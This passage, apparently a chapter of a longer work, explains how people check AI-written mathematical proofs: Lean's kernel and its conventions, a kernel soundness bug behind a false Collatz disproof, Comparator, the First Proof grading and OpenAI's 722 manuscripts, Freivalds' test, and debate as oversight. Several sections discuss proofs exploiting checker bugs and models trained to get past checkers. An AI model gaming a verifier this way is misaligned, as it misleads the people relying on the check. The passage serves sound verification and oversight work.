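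When Lean accepts a proof, it shows that one exact statement follows from Lean's axioms. A person still has to judge whether that statement matches the claim in the headline.

### How does Lean check a proof?

Every Lean proof starts from definitions. Lean defines the natural numbers as 0 and everything one can reach from 0 by repeatedly adding one. Two rules define addition. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding *m* + 1 to *n* gives one more than *n* + *m*.

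The next part is the statement, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Writing a statement doesn't prove it, since Lean also lets someone write 2 + 2 = 5, which is false but grammatical.

The proof is an object called a proof term, which records why the statement follows from the definitions. For 2 + 2 = 4, the second rule turns 2 + 2 into one more than 2 + 1, then into two more than 2 + 0. The first rule replaces 2 + 0 with 2. Two more than 2 is 4, so both sides are the same number, and the proof term only has to record that a number equals itself.

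A claim about infinitely many numbers needs a longer term. For example, neither rule directly states that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n*. The term that proves this has one part showing that 0 + 0 = 0, and another that turns a proof for any *n* into a proof for *n* + 1. The second part works because 0 + (*n* + 1) is one more than 0 + *n*, which equals *n* by the proof for *n*. Together the two parts cover every natural number, and Lean has to check each only once.

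A small trusted program called the kernel does this checking, and the proof terms it checks are untrusted (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, lecture notes, 2026). People rarely write the terms by hand. They use commands that generate them, or ask an AI model to write the code. Neither the commands nor the model has to be reliable, because the finished term is a certificate that the kernel checks, like the factors of a challenge number.

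The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof. Lean normally uses three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same, as a 12-hour clock does with 3:00 and 15:00. Mathematicians routinely rely on such principles.

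A reader has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel and the computer that runs it, and to understand the statement and the definitions it uses. The reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof or read its thousands of intermediate results.

### When the statement means something else

A statement in Lean can mislead. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers and every operation has to return a value. Dividing by zero gives 0 for the same reason.

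Suppose someone asks an AI system whether two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero. In ordinary arithmetic they can't. But if the question is written in Lean as a request for natural numbers *a* and *b* with *a* ≠ *b* and *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 is a correct answer, and the kernel accepts it. Lean also accepts *x* = 0 as a solution to 1/*x* = 0.

These conventions don't make Lean's mathematics contradictory. You can't get from 1/0 = 0 to 1 = 0 by multiplying both sides by 0, because the theorem that allows this step requires the divisor not to be 0. The problem is only that Lean's "−" and "/" sometimes differ from the operations readers have in mind. Switching to integers, where 2 − 3 is −1, fixes the subtraction example. For division, the statement should require that *x* isn't 0.

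Some mistakes in a statement are easier to notice because they make it false. The claim that (*n* − 3) + 3 = *n* for every natural number *n* fails in Lean when *n* is 2, because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, and 0 + 3 is 3. Nobody can prove the claim, and its author will probably find the mistake when attempts to prove it fail. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then passes the check.

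The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives another example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's two lines of Lean look like this theorem but use natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false, and Lean will not accept a proof of it. But anyone who asked an AI system for either a proof or a disproof could get a valid disproof of it within seconds.

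An open-ended question also leaves room for a useless answer. The documentation of *Comparator*, a program for judging Lean proofs, gives the example of a hypothetical challenge to complete the statement "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if ___". Whoever set the challenge wants "true" or "false" in the blank, but a solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the statement easy to prove.

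### How long does it take to read the statement?

In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page paper by an OpenAI model called Sol, with a proposed answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Grothendieck asked whether a similar rule holds for group schemes, which are geometric relatives of groups. Sol's paper gave a counterexample of order 4.

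Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which Anthropic's Fable produced within four hours. He reports in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he checked the Lean version in less than five minutes. The 1,076-line file compiled, and its final theorem stated that a counterexample existed. Every concept in that statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose definitions human experts have checked carefully.

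Other statements take much longer to read because Mathlib lacks the definitions they use. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state.

Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. A system from the company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

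A computer-checked proof of a classification of groups is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition wrongly left a group off the list, the classification would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were too broad and let in groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so someone still has to read the definitions to rule this out.

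### Does the file prove the whole result?

Even a clear Lean theorem may cover only part of what a paper claims. Buzzard examined the Lean code that OpenAI released with 290 of its 722 mathematics manuscripts in October. For about 38 of the 290, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

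OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It had published Lean code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished at the time. A reader who saw a Lean file beside each paper could easily have assumed that the code checked more than it did. The gap means that the main claim of the paper on Lech's conjecture needs another kind of check, but it isn't evidence that the paper is wrong.

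A theorem may also depend on a condition. In May 2026 ChatGPT wrote a paper with a counterexample that answered a question posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Buzzard first asked whether the proof was in Lean, and it was not. Less than a week later, the company Logical Intelligence sent him a formalization of the entire paper. Buzzard and a colleague found that it proved only that the counterexample works if a certain deep theorem of number theory is true.

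The condition was reasonable because mathematicians already accepted the deep theorem, so the check covered everything new in ChatGPT's paper. But the theorem's proof takes more than 100 pages and relies on class field theory, a large subject from the early 20th century. In 2025, Buzzard had thought formalizing the necessary part was a fantasy.

On 26 June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version of the proof that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as many as volunteers had put into Mathlib in nine years. Buzzard called some of the code horrible, which doesn't make the proof less valid but does make it harder to learn from.

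Such gaps between code and description also occur in small projects. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Can a proof cheat the checker?

The easiest way to cheat is to add an axiom. A Lean file can declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing it. The kernel accepts this because it takes every axiom as given. A command lists all the axioms behind a theorem, so anyone who runs it will notice the extra one.

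The command also exposes unfinished proofs. Lean users write "sorry" where a proof is missing, which lets them work on the rest first. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor can show its blue check marks beside a theorem even if it depends on an unfinished proof elsewhere. A bug outside the kernel can also make the marks appear beside a nonsensical proof, as Trail of Bits showed in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026).

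A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have never found a starting number that fails to reach 1.

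Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains that the disproof relied on a programming mistake in the kernel. Within three days, Kiran Gopinathan had reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers released a fix an hour after he reported it.

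The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs. By coincidence, nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, but the check used a week-old version without the fix.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), a longtime developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to question whether second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in security to find more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These examples came from a search for bugs, but they show that the two programs usually fail in different places.

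### Checkers with their own proofs

A checker can also come with a proof that it works. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote, closely supervised by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains none. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

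The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This is slightly circular, because a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. A mistake in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also make its results wrong. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to verify the translation. A proof that passes both versions could still be wrong, but that would take a much less likely combination of errors.

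In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that people used con-leche in November when they rushed to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. This is sensible when training rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts, because a proof that exploits a bug would get the same reward as a real one. Treating them this way also adds little work for honest users, because the stricter checks run automatically.

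### How do people check a large AI-written proof?

Lean users discussed this in September 2025, after an AI system called Gauss completed a proof of the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem estimates how many primes are below a given number, and the strong version limits how far off that estimate can be.

In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Jason Rute (2025) noted that people usually ask whether Lean accepts the proof, whether it uses only the standard axioms, and whether it passes a recheck with a tool called lean4checker. He argued that these checks miss subtler problems. For example, an AI-written definition may be wrong, or the code may change what a familiar symbol means, so that a person reads one statement while Lean's kernel checks another.

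By the end of the discussion, Rute had a procedure that would avoid reading most of the code. A program traces the main theorem back through the definitions it uses and copies only those into a template, leaving the proofs blank. A person reads the template, Lean4checker rechecks the full project, and another program confirms that the template's statements and definitions match the project's.

For the last step, Rute suggested SafeVerify, a tool by a developer known as GasStationManager. According to *SafeVerify*, the tool compares a file of trusted statements with a file of submitted proofs. A submission fails if it changes a statement, alters a finished definition or uses an extra axiom. At the time, SafeVerify rechecked the submitted file but not the files it imported, so Rute wanted to run lean4checker as well.

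Rute also suggested testing definitions by proving simple facts about them. To test a definition of subtraction, for example, a reader could try to prove that (*a* − *b*) + *b* always equals *a*. The attempt would fail for Lean's natural numbers, alerting the reader to the convention that 2 − 3 is 0.

The stakes were low in this case because mathematicians had known the strong prime number theorem for about a century, so a mistake in Gauss's proof would not have made anyone doubt it. Stating the theorem also required only one definition from outside Mathlib. A new theorem may have no other proof to support it.

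The Lean Language Reference now recommends Comparator for proofs that might be malicious. As in Rute's procedure, a person first writes or checks the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can also run commands that do things such as delete files. It checks that the submitted statement and every definition it uses exactly match those in the trusted file, and that the proof uses no extra axioms. In its strictest mode, it checks the proof with several kernels. If all of this succeeds, the main thing left for a mathematician to judge is the trusted statement.

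In principle anyone can run these checks, but a large proof needs a large computer. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) welcomed in September, has 13 million lines. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and says that the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

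### What did the Navier–Stokes proofs prove?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, poses the problem in four versions. Versions A and B state that a smooth flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. Versions C and D state that some smooth flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. Each pair has one version for fluid in unlimited space and one for a flow that repeats in every direction.

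OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, released on 8 September 2026, came with a written proof and a Lean version. It established statements C and D of the official problem description. In the proof, a smooth force drives a fluid that starts at rest to a breakdown while its energy stays finite. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the formalization and checking took another 17 hours after the AI agents had found the proof.

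The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes C and D as the versions that amount to a disproof. Under the prize's rules, proving one of them is enough. But C does not contradict A, because A is only about fluids with no external force acting on them. Removing the force from OpenAI's example would not settle A either, because the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without a force.

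The unforced case took another ten weeks. On 20 November the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved, with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Their proof also has a Lean version. The unforced result is stronger because a force of zero counts as a smooth force, so it implies the forced result, while a proof that needs a force does not cover fluids without one.

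Both papers prove what their Lean theorems state. A headline such as "AI solves Navier–Stokes" fits either result, so readers can tell which one it refers to only by checking whether the theorem statement includes a force.

### Does the check cover the written proof?

A Lean proof can be correct even if the paper that comes with it is not. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The answer is right, and Lean can confirm it by ordinary arithmetic, but the pupil's method is invalid. If an AI system replaced that method with a valid one while translating the work into Lean, the check would not reveal the mistake.

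Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that something similar happened with OpenAI's proof, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

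Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This matters less for a single theorem, because a person can compare its translated statement with the original line by line.

Formalization can still expose mistakes in a written argument. Before a workshop in July, Buzzard had AI models write an exposition of a theory he needed for his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. He read it and missed an error. He then gave it to the developers of Logos, a formalization tool, who found an explicit counterexample to one of its claims. Buzzard wrote in his post that this was much more useful than a remark that the argument was hard to follow.

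## How do experts check proofs that they struggle to read?

Most of the mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October had no Lean code, so people have to check them by reading. The Xena Project found at least some code with about 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. To save time, a mathematician checking a paper without code usually looks first at the places where a wrong proof is most likely to fail, instead of reading from start to finish.

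### Where to look first

A long proof usually depends on one or two difficult steps, and the rest is fairly routine. A checker tries to find those steps and test them separately, but AI-written proofs can make them hard to spot. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which expert referees graded AI proofs. The referees often found the routine parts worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest steps skimmed over. Some solutions stated that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" without giving them, so a checker can start by looking for that phrase.

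Special cases are quicker to test. Suppose a paper claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. Trying 0, 1 and 2 gives 41, 43 and 47, which are all prime. The claim is false, but a checker who works upwards won't find out until *n* = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. Special cases also test only the claim, so they can't expose a faulty proof of a true theorem.

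A checker can test an argument by asking whether it would also prove something false. Suppose a pupil offers a proof that √2 is not a fraction. The checker replaces 2 with 4 throughout. Since √4 is 2, some step now has to fail. In the usual proof, the step "if 2 divides *a*², then 2 divides *a*" becomes false, because 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. If every step of the pupil's proof still seems to work for 4, the checker knows the proof is wrong before finding the mistake. Researchers can do a similar check using impossibility results, which show that a certain technique can't solve a certain problem. A paper that uses such a technique on that problem has to explain how it gets around the result.

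Checkers also trace citations. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some AI solutions cited papers for results that those papers do not contain. Other citations are accurate but lead to work that nobody has checked. One of OpenAI's manuscripts is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the proof depends on two other new papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86 percent.

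All these tests can miss an error. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, produced two answers to one research problem, and only one was valid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the invalid answer's error as fatal but "highly concealed", and notes that explicit counterexamples are hard to find online. That answer included a second proof, but it relied on the first and so added no support.

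The same problem could mislead a checker in the opposite direction. Specialists assume that matrices can represent the groups in the question, though this is not true of all such groups. A reader who doesn't know the convention might reject a valid proof because it doesn't state this assumption.

### First Proof

The problem that Aletheia answered twice came from First Proof, a project by research mathematicians who wanted to know what AI systems could prove without an expert's help. For the first round, in February 2026, they chose ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but published none of the solutions, so no system could have found them online. *First Proof* (2026) explains that they posted encrypted solutions with the questions. They released the readable solutions a week later.

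The organisers did not grade this round, but mathematicians discussed the entries on a message board. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. However, some answers were nearly impossible to check, and the organisers could not always tell how much of the work a mathematician had guided.

OpenAI attempted all ten problems with limited human supervision. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company concluded after hearing from experts that at least five of its proofs were likely correct. It had also been confident in another proof that turned out to be wrong.

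For the second round, the organisers themselves ran OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around public models. Thirty referees graded the 39 solutions in June without knowing which system had written which, because each solution was identified only by a random animal name. At least two referees placed each solution in one of four categories: essentially flawless, needs minor revisions, needs major revisions, or deserves rejection. The first two counted as a pass.

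A problem counted as solved if its solution needed at most minor revisions, so the organisers gave the referees a test for doubtful cases. A gap was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the fix. Referees could not fail a correct and comprehensible solution for bad writing.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. For two more, at least one solution needed major revisions. On the tenth, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got "six or seven" problems basically right, so its score was still somewhat vague even after formal grading.

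| Round | Answers | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | All public entries | Mathematicians on a message board | At least six of ten solved |
| February | OpenAI | OpenAI, after expert feedback | At least five of ten likely correct |
| February | Aletheia, on one disputed problem | Seven experts | Five judged it correct |
| June | Four systems combined | Two or three referees per solution | Seven of ten passed |

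Some solutions passed without offering a new idea. The geometer Richard Schwartz set a variant of a theorem he had already published about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He wrote in advance that a correct solution unlike his own would wildly impress him. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several solutions reused his terms and labels without citing him. On a problem about random processes, however, one system impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution.

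### What does a split vote mean?

Only five of seven experts judged Aletheia's answer to the disputed problem correct, so whether it counts as solved depends on whether a majority is enough or all the experts have to agree. Aletheia gave two answers to the other problem, and the credit depends on whether one right answer is enough. Someone who sees only a total can't tell which rules were used to calculate it.

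How strongly a five-to-two vote in favor of a proof supports it depends on which mistakes experts tend to make. Suppose each expert independently gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time, whether the proof is right or wrong. The vote is then 64 times as likely for a correct proof as for a wrong one. But experts are more likely to miss a subtle error than to see one that isn't there. Suppose instead that each expert independently accepts a wrong proof half the time and rejects a correct one 10 percent of the time. Then about 12 percent of correct proofs would get exactly this vote, compared with about 16 percent of wrong ones, so the vote would be weak evidence against the proof.

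Voting is also an odd way to settle the matter, because the two dissenters' reasons would be more useful than the count. If one of them can point to a false step, the five who missed it should change their minds. If they only think the proof leaves out too much detail, all seven may agree about the mathematics and disagree about how much a proof has to spell out.

### The 722 manuscripts

First Proof's referees had to learn ten problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an unreleased model's results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them.

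According to Leech and colleagues, the "progress" OpenAI claimed on the 372 problems includes full solutions to 63 percent and special cases of another 27 percent. They also count 78 counterexamples among the results. Counterexamples are often easier to check than general proofs, because the reader only has to confirm that one object has the stated properties.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A single sign can determine whether an equation has any solutions, since *x*² = 1 has two real solutions and *x*² = −1 has none. None of the three papers came with Lean code.

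Three papers out of 722 is about 0.4 percent, but the error rate could be higher, because nobody could have read all the papers in a day. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Human papers contain mistakes too. When Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Some human proofs have also waited years for a full check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 is 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check was complete on 10 November 2026.

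### Unique Games: true, but why?

One of OpenAI's October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles like this one. The letters *x*, *y* and *z* each stand for 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around as on a three-hour clock. The rules *x* − *y* = 1, *y* − *z* = 1 and *z* − *x* = 1 all hold if *x* is 2, *y* is 1 and *z* is 0. If the last rule is *z* − *x* = 2 instead, no choice satisfies all three, because the left sides always add up to 0 but the right sides add up to 4, which is 1 on this clock.

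When all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one letter's value determines the values of the letters connected to it. But the conjecture states that, on a clock with enough hours, it is extremely hard to tell a large puzzle where 99 percent of the rules can hold together from one where at most 1 percent can. "Extremely hard" here means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

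This matters for more practical problems, such as dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A known fast method always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division would. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P equals NP.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. The proof uses a strange recursive code unlike those specialists knew. She also complained that the proof drew on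 earlier work without discussing why that work could be used "despite impossibility results".

This last complaint would be a serious reason to suspect a mistake if nobody had checked the proof by computer, but the Unique Games proof came with a Lean version. If the Lean version's final statement matches the conjecture, the conjecture is true, even if the written proof contains a wrong step. There must then be a way around the impossibility results that the paper fails to explain.

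Moshkovitz had always believed the conjecture, though many of her colleagues doubted it. That evening she could be fairly sure she had been right, but she couldn't say why. She still thought there might be another proof, based on a more natural code.

Experts' expectations are less useful for checking a proof when its result is surprising. The same release included a solution to a problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The question was whether a quantum computer with the right table of yes-or-no answers could carry out any quantum operation efficiently. The paper's answer is yes, and Aaronson writes that most people in the field had expected no. A sensible reader would check such a proof more carefully than one with an expected result.

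### Who has time to read them?

Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, a First Proof organiser, as saying that one of the main findings of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Each of the 39 solutions had at least two referees, so the round required at least 78 reports, or 2.6 per referee. Two reports on each of OpenAI's 722 papers would make 1,444 reports, which would take more than 550 referees at the same workload.

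Even that figure is optimistic. The June solutions could be no longer than 12 pages, while one of OpenAI's papers runs to 199. Every June problem also already had a human solution, unlike open problems. Leech and colleagues report that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average, and very few experts could referee a long paper outside their speciality in that time.

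A paper's author used to be the first person to check it. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians, described the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Someone who prompts an AI system may be unable to do any of this, which leaves the first check to readers.

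AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI released its results a week later and said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice about how to publish them. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the release outright, accusing OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request and calling the posting of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power".

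### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) recalls that OpenAI's response to the statement gave the first impetus for the advisory group AGMAI, though he stresses that its members are independent and unpaid.

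On this view, an unreadable proof leaves most of the work undone. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the October papers "the beginning, not the completion".

A correct result can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about formulas with yes-or-no inputs. They also proved that, if the conjecture was true, quantum computers could have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits. An attempted proof of the conjecture in 2019 turned out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI proved it in November 2026. The limit on quantum computers followed immediately, because the step from the conjecture to the limit was already 17 years old and well understood.

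OpenAI's 199-page paper had a similar effect. It proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a certain function equals zero. Number theorists had proved many theorems by assuming something of this kind, and some of those theorems no longer need the assumption. Leech and colleagues found four other papers in the release that cite the result, and at least one follow-up from outside. All of these depend on the result being true, so for them the Lean check matters more than the exposition.

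Someone who wants to change the theorem needs to know more than that it is true. A programmer looking for a fast way to separate 90 percent of the achievable rivals can give up now, without reading a page of the Unique Games proof. A researcher who wants to know whether the same limit applies when there are three teams, or when every person has only a few rivals, has to look for other theorems or find out which parts of the proof still work. To find that out, the researcher needs the kind of explanation that Moshkovitz was looking for.

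## Can AI help people check AI?

AI models could do some of the refereeing that mathematicians have no time for, and people already use them as checkers. For example, the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice attack had models help estimate the computing resources it would need. But models make mistakes when they check answers, and the checker may be weaker than the model that wrote the answer. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that, on some problems, a weak checker can reliably catch a strong solver's mistakes by running random tests on the answer.

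### Freivalds' test

The standard example is the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying a matrix A by a matrix B means pairing each row of A with each column of B, multiplying the numbers that line up, and adding the results. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, this schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a solver returns 51 in place of 50. The checker tosses a coin for each column and keeps the columns whose coins land heads. If it keeps only the second column, it multiplies A by the second column of B, (6, 8), and gets 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 and 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The solver's second column has 22 and 51, so the checker rejects the answer.

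If only the first column comes up heads, the checker gets 19 and 43. These match the solver's first column, so the checker misses the mistake. If both columns come up heads, the checker adds them together before multiplying, adds the solver's two columns together, and finds that the results don't match. If neither column comes up heads, there is nothing to compare. Two of the four possible results therefore expose the wrong number.

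For matrices of any size, one round misses a wrong answer with probability at most one half. To see why, suppose a column of the solver's answer contains a mistake, and the checker tosses the coin for that column last. Including the column changes the gap between the checker's result and the solver's, so the gap can't be zero both with the column and without it. At least one outcome of the last toss therefore exposes the mistake.

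Twenty rounds miss a wrong answer at most once in 2²⁰ tries, which is less than once in a million. For the matrices with 1,000 rows, they take about 60 million small steps, or 6 percent of the schoolbook work. This error bound applies to every wrong answer, even one designed to pass, as long as the solver can't predict the tosses. A solver who knew that only the first column would come up heads could return the wrong 51 without being caught.

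### What does an interactive proof guarantee?

In an interactive proof, the checker also asks the solver questions. Ann used one to convince the colour-blind Ben that her two balls differed, and he only had to remember whether he had swapped them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes two guarantees such a proof should give. Soundness means that even a solver who tries to deceive the checker is unlikely to convince it of a false claim. Completeness means that an honest solver who knows a claim is true can convince the checker. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most *q*, it survives *T* rounds with probability at most *q* to the power *T*. Even when *q* is 90 percent, 132 rounds bring the risk below one in a million.

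The calculation requires that a false claim has a fresh chance of failing in every round. Suppose one referee in ten has a misconception that hides a certain error. More questions won't help that referee find it, so the risk of missing the error stays at 10 percent however long the conversation lasts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reviewing a language model's answer may misjudge even a prescribed check, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question.

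Proving that a check is reliable requires a precisely stated problem. Whether a matrix is the product of two others doesn't depend on who checks, so Freivalds could prove a limit on how often his test accepts a wrong answer. If the question is whether a research plan is promising, people may disagree about which answers are wrong, and nobody can calculate how often a bad plan would pass a check. The most a researcher can do is measure how often a checker errs on a sample of plans. A low error rate on a sample is a weaker guarantee than soundness, because a model trained to get past the checker may find the rare bad plans that the checker accepts.

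### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right.

Chess shows how AI could help people check AI. Suppose a judge can't tell whether White can force a win within 20 moves. One strong player says yes and another says no, so they play the position out. The judge only has to know the rules. If both play perfectly, the result gives the right answer, and the judge never has to examine the many other games they could have played.

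*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that debate with enough rounds can certify exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. The class contains all of NP and probably much more. The paper argues that this result doesn't by itself show that people could supervise AI on all such problems, because any theory of supervision also has to deal with how models learn.

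A judge can't settle most questions by looking at a final board position. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on such questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

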